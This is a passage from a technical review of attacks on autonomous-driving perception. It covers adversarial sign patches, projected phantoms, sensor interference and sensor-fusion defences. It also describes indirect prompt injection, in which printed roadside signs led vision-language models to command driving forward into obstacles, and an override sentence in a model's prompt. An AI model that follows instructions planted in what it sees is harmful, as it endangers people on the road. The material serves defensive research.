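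The published transfer rates did not predict these results. One successful patch came from RP2, which had transferred between academic models in only 18.9% of cases. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, although its developers had reported success against a commercial vehicle. The published rates for the three methods averaged 51.6%, compared with 6.7% here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because none was publicly available, but their versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the original surrogate models.

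Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these patches do not work on commercial cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

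### Why a car's memory of signs changes what counts as success

During the tests, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it left the camera's view. They then showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. Ordinary tracking retains a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign's position and cleared it only after passing that point.

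With such a memory, a single detection defeats an attempt to hide a sign. Suppose the car has m separate chances to register a sign as it approaches, and the patch succeeds at each with probability x. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability x^m. A fake sign needs to succeed only once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. For x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and faking in 97%, though both attacks would succeed 50% of the time if measured frame by frame.

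To apply this to measured patches, Wang and colleagues set m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the detector first recognises the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. They divided the approach into n stretches and measured the success rate f_i in each. The estimated success of hiding over the whole approach is the product of the f_i, each raised to the power m/n, so it is zero if the patch always fails in any one stretch.

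They printed the three patches again and recorded them outdoors, using academic detectors and speeds of 25 to 35 mph in the formula.

| Hiding method | Frames hidden, known detector | Whole approach, known detector | Frames hidden, other detectors | Whole approach, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018 version) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Method from 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
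| Method from 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Fake signs, by contrast, had a higher success rate over a whole approach than frame by frame. The 2019 method can also create a stop sign, and on a known detector its fakes succeeded in about a third as many frames as its hiding patches. Over a whole approach, the estimated success rate for fakes rose to 87.6%, and to 64.2% on other detectors. A design with a small pattern nested inside a larger one, intended to cover near and far distances, raised frame-level success by 22% but raised the whole-approach estimate only from 98.2% to 100%.

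The formula treats the opportunities as independent, but the same patch in the same light will tend to fail or succeed repeatedly. The true figure for hiding is therefore probably higher than the product, and the figure for faking is probably lower. Memory also can't explain every failed attack on the commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that was fooled had it.

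The slow driving probably made hiding the sign harder too. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the slower car has about six times as many chances to detect the sign. If a patch independently had a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign at each chance, the sign would stay hidden through five chances 59% of the time, but through 30 only 4% of the time. A repeat at road speed might find more successful attacks. It should also record how the car responds, since these tests measured whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car braked.

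### Projected images, road patterns and interference with the sensor

A projector can create a phantom, an image of a person or sign that a detector classifies as real because it has the right outline and texture. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real. A car that memorises a sign after one second might react to a projection that lasts only one second.

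Daylight limits the method. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over 2 square metres adds 1,500 lux, about 5% of the sunlight that Wang and colleagues measured on their rooftop. On a street lit at 10 lux, the same picture would be 150 times brighter than the surface around it. The attacker also needs a suitable surface, and sensors that measure distance could expose the phantom because it is flat.

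Patterns on the road can mislead lane detection in a similar way. If a false marking turns the inferred lane by two degrees, a car at 20 m/s drifts sideways at 0.7 m/s. A 1.8 m wide car starting in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would cross the line after 1.2 seconds. The pattern has to cover enough of the road to dominate the estimate for that long, and other cars may hide it or wear it away.

Interference can also target the image sensor itself:

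- Intense light causes overexposure, like natural glare but at a moment the attacker chooses. Deng and colleagues report that it was most damaging at short range in the dark. Lasers have also damaged cameras by heating them.
- Sound at the right frequency can make a motion sensor report movement that is not happening. If the camera uses that sensor to stabilise its image, the correction itself blurs the picture. Deng and colleagues cite an attack on a drone's gyroscope that made it fall, but a car's housing and road noise would weaken the effect.
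- Electromagnetic interference can disturb the voltages that carry pixel values and leave stripes or false colours. The signal weakens with distance, and shielding reduces it further.

All three attacks are better at destroying an image than at adding a convincing object to it, so they mostly amount to jamming. A translucent sticker on the lens, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), gives the attacker finer control without altering the objects in the scene. But it requires physical access to the car, which the usual threat model excludes.

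### Text that a model follows as an instruction

A vision-language model can read text in an image, so an attacker may be able to steer it with a written sentence. The model processes the driving question and the text in the scene through the same network, and nothing reliably stops it from treating the scene text as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It does not work on a conventional sign detector, which can mistake a poster for a stop sign but cannot follow a sentence written on it.

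In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs could make a vision-language model choose an attacker's action. They used DriveLM, a method that asks the model a chain of questions about images from six cameras and then requests an action. They tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5, by inserting signs into recorded driving images and counting how often this worked. In one scene, the car was waiting while pedestrians crossed in front of it.

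Signs that simply gave an order often failed. "Go Onward" and "Proceed" did not move the car, but "Proceed" worked after its colours were changed. Burbano and colleagues therefore had another language model propose wordings, then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked best across several images. This resembles expectation over transformation, but it varies the whole scene instead of the viewing angle. The benefit of using several images was clearest in a drone-landing task. A sign optimised for a single image fell from 84% success on that image to 48% on new ones, while a sign optimised for many images fell only from 73% to 71%.

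When tested on driving images not used in the search, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it. InternVL chose it in 51% of cases with the sign and 33% without it, so most of its apparent failures would have happened anyway. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, and passers-by might not understand them.

Burbano and colleagues ran a physical test using a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. They photographed the scene from the robot's camera under varied lighting, with a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it. GPT-4o's output was a command to move forward in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 93% with the sign beside it, and 4% with no sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then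 cited the sign as evidence that proceeding was safe and gave the command to move forward.

These results are a reason for concern about the design, but they do not measure the risk to any car on sale. The attacker knew what questions the model would be asked and could test signs on it beforehand. The driving tests scored single decisions, and the only closed-loop test involved a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Burbano and colleagues also did not test a model trained for driving or one with a separate collision check. A hybrid such as Waymo's, which runs a vision-language model alongside an object detector, might respond differently.

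An attacker may not need to know the exact question the model is asked. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies models on wearable devices, assumes that the attacker knows only the type of scene and chooses text that works on average across the questions a user might ask there. A driving system probably asks the same few questions in every frame, so they would be easier to guess.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested a related attack that puts the hostile sentence in the model's text prompt. One sentence telling the model to ignore everything else overrode both the images and the model's reasoning. An attacker at the roadside can't reach that prompt. The threat comes from a compromised navigation app or cloud service, so the defences belong in the car's software security.

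Filtering all text out of the image would stop the roadside attack, but it would also remove real signs, including those held up by road workers. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources would also exclude legitimate ones, because a public road has no fixed list of people entitled to direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction suits the situation. They also suggest adapting certified defences against patches, which guarantee a correct answer despite patches up to a given size.

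### Changing a planned path

The target may also be an end-to-end model with no text or labels to change. One early design that Deng and colleagues describe predicts the steering angle directly from front-camera images. The attacker can keep the earlier method but replace the wrong label with a wrong path. If p(·) is the path the model plans for an image, the attacker maximises

E_{t∼T}[‖p(t(x′)) − p(t(x))‖],

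the average distance between the paths planned with and without the patch. A more dangerous version rewards deviation in one direction, such as towards oncoming traffic.

A patch that causes a large deviation in tests on recorded images may not cause one on the road, and only a closed-loop test can show whether it does. If a patch turns the planned path by two degrees for half a second at 20 m/s, the car moves 35 cm sideways. Its camera then records the lane from the new position, so the car can steer back. If the patch keeps its effect as the view changes, the error grows to 1.4 m within two seconds.

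Burbano and colleagues add that patches designed to change a steering angle are hard to use against systems that first decide on an action in words, because the patch's size and viewing angle are limited. Evidence from one architecture therefore may not apply to another. For instance, an end-to-end model has no separate tracking stage to filter out a brief error, though a model that uses several frames may do something similar internally.

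### Does a fluent description show that the model used the image?

Developers sometimes present written explanations as an advantage of vision-language models, but these explanations help a person check the reasoning behind a decision only if they depend on the scene. A model could write "slow down, because pedestrians may cross" without any camera input, since the sentence suits most city streets.

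*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models with a benchmark called DriveBench. Ten were general-purpose and two had been adapted for driving. The models answered questions about 200 moments from recorded drives, covering the movement of nearby objects, their future motion, safe actions and the car's own behaviour. Each model was tested with clean images, images corrupted in 15 ways, and entirely black images. The corruptions covered weather and darkness, obstructed lenses, camera failures, motion blur and transmission errors.

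The table gives results for six of the models. Perception accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving. Guessing would give about 33%. Another language model scored the planning answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Planning, clean | Planning, corrupted | Planning, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
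| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 31.9 | 28.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% | 57.0 | 54.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 45.3 | 44.4 | 27.6 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 60.0 | 61.3 | 46.9 |

Most models' planning scores hardly changed when the images were corrupted. The corruptions did remove useful information, since people did much worse on the multiple-choice questions with the corrupted images. GPT-4o's scores barely fell even when it received no information from the cameras, so stable scores are not good evidence of robustness.

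Xie and colleagues traced some of this to the questions. Each question named the camera and gave the object's coordinates in the image, so a model could guess from these how the object was moving. In the original dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but one model still replied "going ahead" under every corruption.

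The written answers show the same reliance on likely guesses. When simulated water covered the lens, most of the models examined listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible in the images. In another example, GPT-4o took motion blur as a sign of high speed and received full marks because the car happened to be moving fast.

The results do not show that vision-language models in general ignore the image. Three of the six models in the table lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy without the image. Two of those three fell well below the guessing rate, which suggests that they refused to answer or responded oddly to a black picture. With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so GPT-4o could have gained a little from the images without the test showing it. All these models are now old, and their successors need to be tested.

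### Removing and replacing the image

The simplest test of whether a model uses its cameras is to replace the image with a black one. If accuracy stays the same, the benchmark can't show that it does. A drop is harder to interpret, because a black image is unusual and may change the model's behaviour for other reasons.

Replacing the image avoids that problem. The tester asks the model the same question about two scenes with different right answers, such as one where the car ahead is turning left and one where a car at the same position in the image is going straight. A model that ignores the images and repeats one answer gets half the questions right, but never both in a pair. The share of pairs a model answers correctly is therefore much better evidence than ordinary accuracy that it uses the images.

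A tester can also edit a single object in the image. If the model still describes a "pedestrian crossing ahead" after the tester removes the pedestrian, the description did not come from the image. Editing can leave visible traces, so the test needs a control in which the tester removes something irrelevant, such as a distant tree, and checks that the answer stays the same. The test also works for end-to-end models if the tester compares planned paths instead of written answers. Adding a sign with an inappropriate instruction would extend the test to the attack in *CHAI*, where the model did use the image and the sign misled it.

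When an image lacks the information needed to answer, a useful benchmark would accept a refusal and penalise a confident answer, even a correct one. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points for dark images and for failed cameras. Some models began to reply that they could not determine the object's movement, which they seldom did without the hint. Multiple-choice scoring counts such a reply as an error, but a car with a failed camera needs that reply to start its fallback.

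## Working out what sensor fusion adds

Sensor fusion can correct one sensor's error with another sensor's data, but the amount of error that remains depends on how the system combines them. The simplest way to combine two measurements of the same distance is an average that gives the more precise sensor more weight. If sensor i reports a distance xᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ, the fused distance is

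x̂ = (Σ xᵢ/σᵢ²) / (Σ 1/σᵢ²).

Weighting each sensor's distance reading by the inverse of its variance gives the smallest random error of any weighted average, provided the errors are independent and centred on the true distance. A lidar with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gets a weight of 100, and a radar with a standard deviation of 0.5 m gets a weight of 4. The fused distance has a standard deviation of 1/√104, or 0.098 m, which is barely lower than the lidar's 0.1 m.

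If an attacker shifts the lidar reading by 4 m, the fused distance moves by 4 × 100/104, or 3.85 m. The unaffected radar corrects only 15 cm of the error. The calculated standard deviation stays at 0.098 m, because it depends on the sensors' rated precision and not on how far apart their readings are.

Comparing the two readings would reveal a problem. Without an attack, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51 m, so a gap of 4 m is almost eight standard deviations. But the gap doesn't show which sensor is wrong, since a 4 m error in the radar would produce the same gap.

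### Keeping every distance that enough sensors support

Interval fusion, which the computer scientist Keith Marzullo published in 1990, gives up some precision to guarantee that its result contains the true distance, as long as not too many sensors are wrong. Each sensor reports a range of distances that should contain the true one. The designer assumes that at most f of the n sensors are wrong, in which case at least n − f of the ranges contain the true distance. The algorithm finds every distance that lies in at least n − f ranges and returns the span from the smallest to the largest.

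The table shows the results for a car 50 m ahead, with three sensors and f = 1. A distance then needs the support of two sensors.

| Situation | Radar | Camera | Lidar | Fused range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49–51 m | 45–55 m | 49.8–50.2 m | 49–51 m |
| Lidar shifted away | 49–51 m | 45–55 m | 54.0–54.4 m | 49–54.4 m |
| Lidar shifted closer | 49–51 m | 45–55 m | 45.6–46.0 m | 45.6–51 m |
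| Lidar shifted far away | 49–51 m | 45–55 m | 60.0–60.4 m | 49–51 m |
| Camera and lidar both shifted | 49–51 m | 52–62 m | 54.0–54.4 m | 54.0–54.4 m |

With the lidar reading shifted to 54 m, the fused range still contains 50 m. Its near end stays at 49 m, so a car that brakes for the nearest possible distance would not brake late. Shifting the lidar reading closer makes the car brake earlier than it needs to.

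The attacker also has to keep the false reading close to the others. Since the fused range contains the true distance, any sensor whose range lies entirely outside it must be wrong. This test catches a lidar reading of 60 m but misses one of 54 m, because the 54 m reading overlaps the camera's wide range. A more precise camera, with a range of 48 to 52 m, would have let the test catch the 54 m reading too.

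The guarantee fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way. The fused range is then 54.0 to 54.4 m, which looks precise but excludes the true distance. The check for wrong sensors also fails, because it flags the radar, the only correct sensor.

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee explain in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* how the width of the fused range depends on f. If f is less than a third of n, the fused range is no wider than some correct sensor's range. If f is at least a third but less than half of n, the fused range is no wider than some sensor's range, but that sensor may be under attack. If f is half of n or more, the fused range can be arbitrarily wide.

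Three sensors with f = 1 fall just short of the stronger bound, so adding a fourth helps considerably. Suppose a second radar reports 49.2 to 51.2 m while the spoofed lidar reports 54.0 to 54.4 m. A distance must now lie within the ranges of three sensors, so the fused range shrinks to between 49.2 and 51 m, which exposes the lidar as faulty. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) similarly found that Marzullo's algorithm performed well when no more than a third of them were faulty.

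Counting the sensors on a car can overstate this protection. Two lidars of the same model share the same weaknesses, and one attacker's beam may reach both. If it does, a single attack makes both sensors wrong, and f = 1 is too low.

### The sensors an attacker gains most from

Ivanov and colleagues prove that an attacker gains most by controlling the most precise sensors. In the three-sensor example, spoofing the camera achieves nothing. Any distance that two sensors support must lie in the radar's range or the lidar's, so the fused range stays within 49 to 51 m. Spoofing the lidar can stretch the fused range almost to either end of the camera's 10 m-wide range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore advise designers to protect the most precise sensors first, even though these seem to need protection least.

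The guarantee also depends on how wide the designer makes each range. The lidar's range of ±0.2 m covers two standard deviations, and a normally distributed error exceeds that about 5% of the time. If the radar's and camera's ranges also cover two standard deviations, there is a 9% chance that at least one of them misses the true distance while the lidar is under attack. At least two sensors are then wrong, so the guarantee no longer applies. Widening the ranges to three standard deviations cuts this chance to about 0.5% but makes the fused range 50% wider.

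Earlier measurements can narrow the fused range. Suppose the range was 49 to 51 m a tenth of a second ago, and the distance to the car ahead can change at a rate of at most 20 m/s. The distance must now be between 47 and 53 m, which narrows the attacked range from 49–54.4 m to 49–53 m. Ivanov and colleagues prove that using past measurements never widens the range in systems with known linear motion and limited disturbances.

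Their attacker is stronger than one at the roadside because he controls sensors inside the vehicle and can read the other sensors' messages before sending his own. The width of the fused range therefore depends on the order in which the sensors report. In one calculation with five sensors, two of them under attack, the average width was 6.7 units when the most precise sensors reported first and 10.3 when they reported last.

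Sensors also produce occasional bad readings without an attacker, and each of these counts towards f. A system that treated every brief fault as an attack would soon have ruled out all its sensors. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, set out to distinguish such faults from attacks.

### Recovering distance and speed under attack

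To plan its braking, a car needs the speed of the object ahead as well as its distance. Secure state estimation means recovering both when an attacker controls some of the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the problem with two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) and y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, such as an object's distance and speed, and A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The sensor readings are y, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds e, which can be any size but affects only the sensors under attack.

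Suppose an attacker controls q sensors, and two possible states would give different readings in only 2q sensors. The attacker can make q of those sensors match the false state while the other q match the true one, and the data won't show which half is false. The true state can therefore be recovered only if any two different states give different readings, at some point in time, in more than 2q sensors, so the attacker must control fewer than half the sensors. A system with three sensors can tolerate one compromised sensor and a system with five can tolerate two, but a system with two can't tolerate any.

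Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of A and C reach this limit. A car's sensors can easily be an exception, because designers choose each one to measure something specific. Suppose a lidar and a camera measure the distance to the car ahead, and a third sensor measures only its speed. The speed reading is the same whether the car is 50 or 54 m away, so only the lidar and camera readings distinguish these states. The system then can't correct even one false distance reading, although it has three sensors.

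The most reliable way to recover the state is to search for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the readings. That search can take too long when there are many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For three sensors that measure one distance directly, this method gives the median. If the radar reads 50.3 m, the camera 48 m and the spoofed lidar 54.2 m, the median is 50.3 m, whereas inverse-variance weighting would give about 54 m. In some systems, though, the faster method fails where the full search would succeed.

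These proofs assume linear motion, no measurement noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that it takes time to gain control of a sensor. That assumption fits a hacked industrial plant better than a roadside laser, whose effect starts and stops as a car passes.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) extends the approach to noisy measurements. For N sensors of which q are under attack, the method takes every group of N − q sensors and calculates how far each member is from the group's average. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, every group includes at least one correct sensor, so a group whose members agree closely can't be far from the truth.

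### Whether there is an object at all

All these guarantees apply to quantities that every sensor measures. They assume the system has already established that the car in the camera image and the echo in the radar data come from the same object. When one sensor detects no object, it provides no distance to compare with the others. The cause may be a removal attack, but the object may also be out of range, hidden from view, or nonexistent.

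If a system decides whether an object is present by letting its sensors vote, the voting rule determines which attacks succeed. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each independently detect 95% of pedestrians, and the system accepts an object if at least two of them report it. The system then misses 0.7% of pedestrians. If an attacker removes pedestrians from the lidar data, the camera and radar both have to detect them, and the miss rate rises to almost 10%.

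A system that accepts any single report would handle this attack much better, because it would still miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. But one spoofed sensor would then be enough to create a ghost object. Lidar thresholds involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed objects, but here an attacker can choose which kind of error to exploit.

### When sensors fail together

The voting example assumed independent misses, and much of the benefit of fusion depends on that assumption. If two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians, they both miss the same one in 0.01% of cases if their misses are independent. If each sensor misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

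p² + ρp(1 − p).

At a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 0.11%, or 11 times the independent rate.

Bad weather can produce such a correlation even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, and each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians in the rain and 0.26% at other times, or 1% overall. If the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 2.25% of encounters in the rain and almost never otherwise, so the overall joint miss rate is 0.11%. Nearly all of the joint misses occur in the rain, so this figure would be too low for a car that operates in a rainy city.

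Shared equipment and software can also make sensors fail together. A wrong clock or a wrong estimate of the car's rotation affects several sensors at once, and two detectors trained on the same drives may struggle with the same unusual objects. An attacker can also look for a single object that both sensors miss. Test teams therefore need to record which sensors missed each object, because separate miss rates don't show how often the misses coincide.

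### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Fusion systems also differ in when they combine the data:

- Early fusion combines raw data or very simple features. For example, a system can add radar measurements to the camera image as an extra channel.
- Feature-level fusion, also called mid-level fusion, first uses a separate neural network to turn each sensor's data into numerical features. It then merges the features, often on a shared map of the road seen from above.
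- Late fusion keeps the sensors separate until almost the end and then combines their predictions, such as lists of detected objects.

Late fusion makes mistakes easier to trace, because engineers can compare each sensor's list of objects, but it can discard weak evidence too soon. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is at a certain spot are 1 to 100 before any measurement. A few lidar points there are 20 times as likely if she is present as if she is not, and so is a faint shape in the camera image. Either one alone raises the odds to 20 to 100, or a probability of 17%. Together they raise the probability to 80% if they are independent. A late-fusion system that requires a probability of at least 50% from each sensor would discard both, while feature-level fusion could combine them.

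Feature-level fusion lets one sensor's bad data affect the features used for every object. The merged features don't include separate ranges for each sensor, so Marzullo's method can't be applied directly. A designer who wants the method's guarantee has to keep a separate distance estimate from each sensor alongside the fused detector.

Labels for fusion methods are not always consistent. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, classes one system as late fusion because the system joins camera and radar features after separate networks have processed them. Others might call that feature-level fusion. Checking what data each stage passes on is therefore safer than relying on the label.

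### Attacks on fused detectors

Researchers have shown three ways to get around sensor fusion. MSF-ADV (2021) used a 3D-printed object whose shape misled camera and lidar detectors at the same time. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object, so that the image seemed to support the false distance. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that an attack on the camera alone could mislead detectors that also used lidar. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to control every sensor, or even most of them.

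In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues compared attacks on cameras and radar in five open-source fusion systems. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the depth of each part of the image. They altered recorded nuScenes data from one sensor at a time. They blurred or distorted the front-camera images in eight ways. In the radar data, they gave points false distances, removed points or added ghost points.

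The table shows the effect of four of these attacks, each at its strongest setting. A negative number is a loss in a detector's average precision, and a positive number is an increase in a depth estimator's average error.

| System | Vertical camera blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% more radar points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
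| CRN | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA | +116% to +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

Even the mildest vertical blur cut RADIANT's score by 20% and CRN's by 14%. It increased depth error by 251% in Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive system, and by 104% in DORN.

The drop of 25% may understate how badly detection fails in front of the car. nuScenes has six cameras around the vehicle, and the researchers altered only the front one. RADIANT's score fell from 36.3 to between 27.0 and 27.2 under seven of the eight strongest camera attacks, and stronger blur hardly lowered it further. This would be consistent with the detector losing nearly everything in the front view and getting its remaining score from the five unaltered cameras. Results for the front view alone would show whether that happened.

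Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to the systems' reliance on the camera. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. This filters out many false radar points, but the detectors may also miss an object that doesn't appear in the image, however strong its radar echo. A system that loses only 3% of its score when 70% of its radar points are missing probably gets little help from the radar.

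These results are weak evidence that radar is hard to attack. In the ghost test, the researchers measured how many points they added, not whether those points formed a convincing vehicle, and a 50% increase in radar points isn't equivalent to any given amount of blur. The clean scores also differ between the camera and radar experiments (47.3 and 57.5 for CRN), so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The study does show that a second sensor adds little protection when the system uses it only as a minor supplement to the first.

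### Weighting each sensor by its current reliability

A fixed weighting is a poor choice when the quality of the data changes from moment to moment. Park and colleagues showed that a snow-covered camera can make a lidar-radar detector worse, and their RAF system estimates how reliable each part of the image is. It assigns each location a reliability R between 0 and 1 and multiplies the camera features there by

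α + (1 − α)R.

When α is 0.2, a fully reliable part of the image keeps all of its influence and a fully obscured part keeps a fifth of it.

No dataset labels the reliability of every pixel, so Park and colleagues created approximate labels for training. They had sorted the drives into clear, partly obscured and fully obscured views. They trained the network to match camera features with lidar-radar features from the same place in clear images, and to treat them as mismatched in fully obscured ones. They then used the resulting similarity scores as reliability labels, including for the partly obscured images. To allow for slight misalignment, the system searched a small window around each expected location for the best match.

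The table shows average precision in bird's-eye view for two lidar-radar detectors on the K-Radar dataset. "Ordinary camera" means that Park and colleagues added a camera and retrained the whole detector without reliability weighting.

| Camera view | L4DR alone | With ordinary camera | With RAF | 3D-LRF alone | With ordinary camera | With RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
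| Partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

RAF gains most over the ordinary camera when the view is partly or fully obscured. A fully blocked camera provides no useful information, and RAF prevents almost all of the damage it would otherwise cause. Across all weather conditions, RAF improved L4DR from 77.5 to 82.0 and 3D-LRF from 64.5 to 71.0. In heavy snow, the gains were 6.6 and 13.6 points, respectively.

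The training signal mattered more than the weighting itself. When Park and colleagues trained the weights only on whether the network's detections were correct, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. A designer therefore can't assume that a network that can reduce a sensor's weight will learn when to do so.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has three branches that detect objects from the camera, the lidar or both. A routing network chooses a branch separately for each possible object, using an estimate of the overall driving conditions and the data around that object. It can use the camera for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points and the lidar for a nearby car obscured by glare in the image.

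On nuScenes-C, SARFusion scored 64.8 mAP in snow, 69.7 in rain, 69.2 in fog and 68.3 in strong sunlight, compared with 71.1 on the original data. It beat the best competitor in the comparison by 1.3 points in snow, 3.2 in rain, 7.8 in fog and 2.0 in strong sunlight.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from routing. On the original data, a single fused branch scored 70.7, and three branches with routing scored 70.8. Adding the estimate of driving conditions raised the score to 71.1. Zhao and colleagues did not report the single-branch version's results in bad weather, where routing should help most.

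Neither RAF nor SARFusion has been shown to work against an attacker. RAF estimates only the camera's reliability, so a spoofed lidar keeps its full influence. SARFusion can rely less on the lidar, but it was trained to do so on degraded or missing data, and a convincing spoofed object may look like good data. An attacker might also dazzle the camera so that the system relies more on the spoofed lidar. Tests of reliability-weighted fusion should include this combined attack.

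### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the system has to choose which sensor to rely on when they disagree with the cameras. He is partly right. A disagreement between two sensors about a distance doesn't reveal which one is wrong, and Park and colleagues' results confirm that an extra sensor can make detection worse. Extra sensors also need calibration and computing power. Adding a camera with RAF slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover almost 5 m between results instead of 3.7 m.

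The case against braking hard when only the radar reports an object is stronger when real hazards are rare. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in one moment out of 10,000 and the camera misses 1% of them, or one moment out of a million. If the radar reports a ghost in one moment out of 10,000, ghosts cause about 99% of the cases in which only the radar reports an object. A car that braked hard in all these cases would almost always brake for nothing, and would put the people behind it at risk.

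Removing radar from a car leaves the camera's mistakes in place. If the camera and radar each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the radar detects 89% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. A camera-only car has no independent measurement to catch those misses. This matters particularly for the failures NHTSA is investigating, in which Tesla's system did not detect in time that its cameras were impaired.

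The system can also slow slightly, collect more frames and brake harder if the object persists, which is better than ignoring the radar or braking hard for every echo. A third sensor would help more. If lidar ghosts also appeared in one moment out of 10,000 and were independent of radar ghosts, the two would coincide in one moment out of 100 million. Most real pedestrians missed by the camera would still appear on both radar and lidar. An attacker who can spoof lidar and radar together would defeat this check, but that requires more equipment and coordination than deceiving one sensor.

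Published results support using more than one kind of sensor. On K-Radar, adding lidar to the camera-radar detector CRN raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 over all weather, and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. In the SARFusion comparison, the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 27.9 in simulated fog, while the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 43.8. An older lidar detector, PointPillars, scored only 24.5, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of sensor. These results don't settle the argument about Tesla, because DETR3D dates from 2021 and Tesla trains on far more driving data than these public datasets contain.

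A fair test would compare the same model trained on the same drives with and without lidar and radar, using equal computing power. It would measure missed objects and unnecessary braking in clear weather, in bad weather and during attacks on each sensor. If the camera-only version did as well in all these conditions, that would strongly support Musk's argument. The current evidence instead suggests handling conflicts between sensors in the fusion method rather than removing the sensors that reveal them.

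## Attaching a calibrated uncertainty or a guarantee to each inference

A planner can leave extra room when a distance estimate is uncertain, but only if it has a realistic measure of that uncertainty. Inverse-variance weighting doesn't provide one, because it uses only the sensors' rated precision. Other methods estimate uncertainty from the data and the model's past errors, or prove that a limited attack can't change the model's output.

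### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

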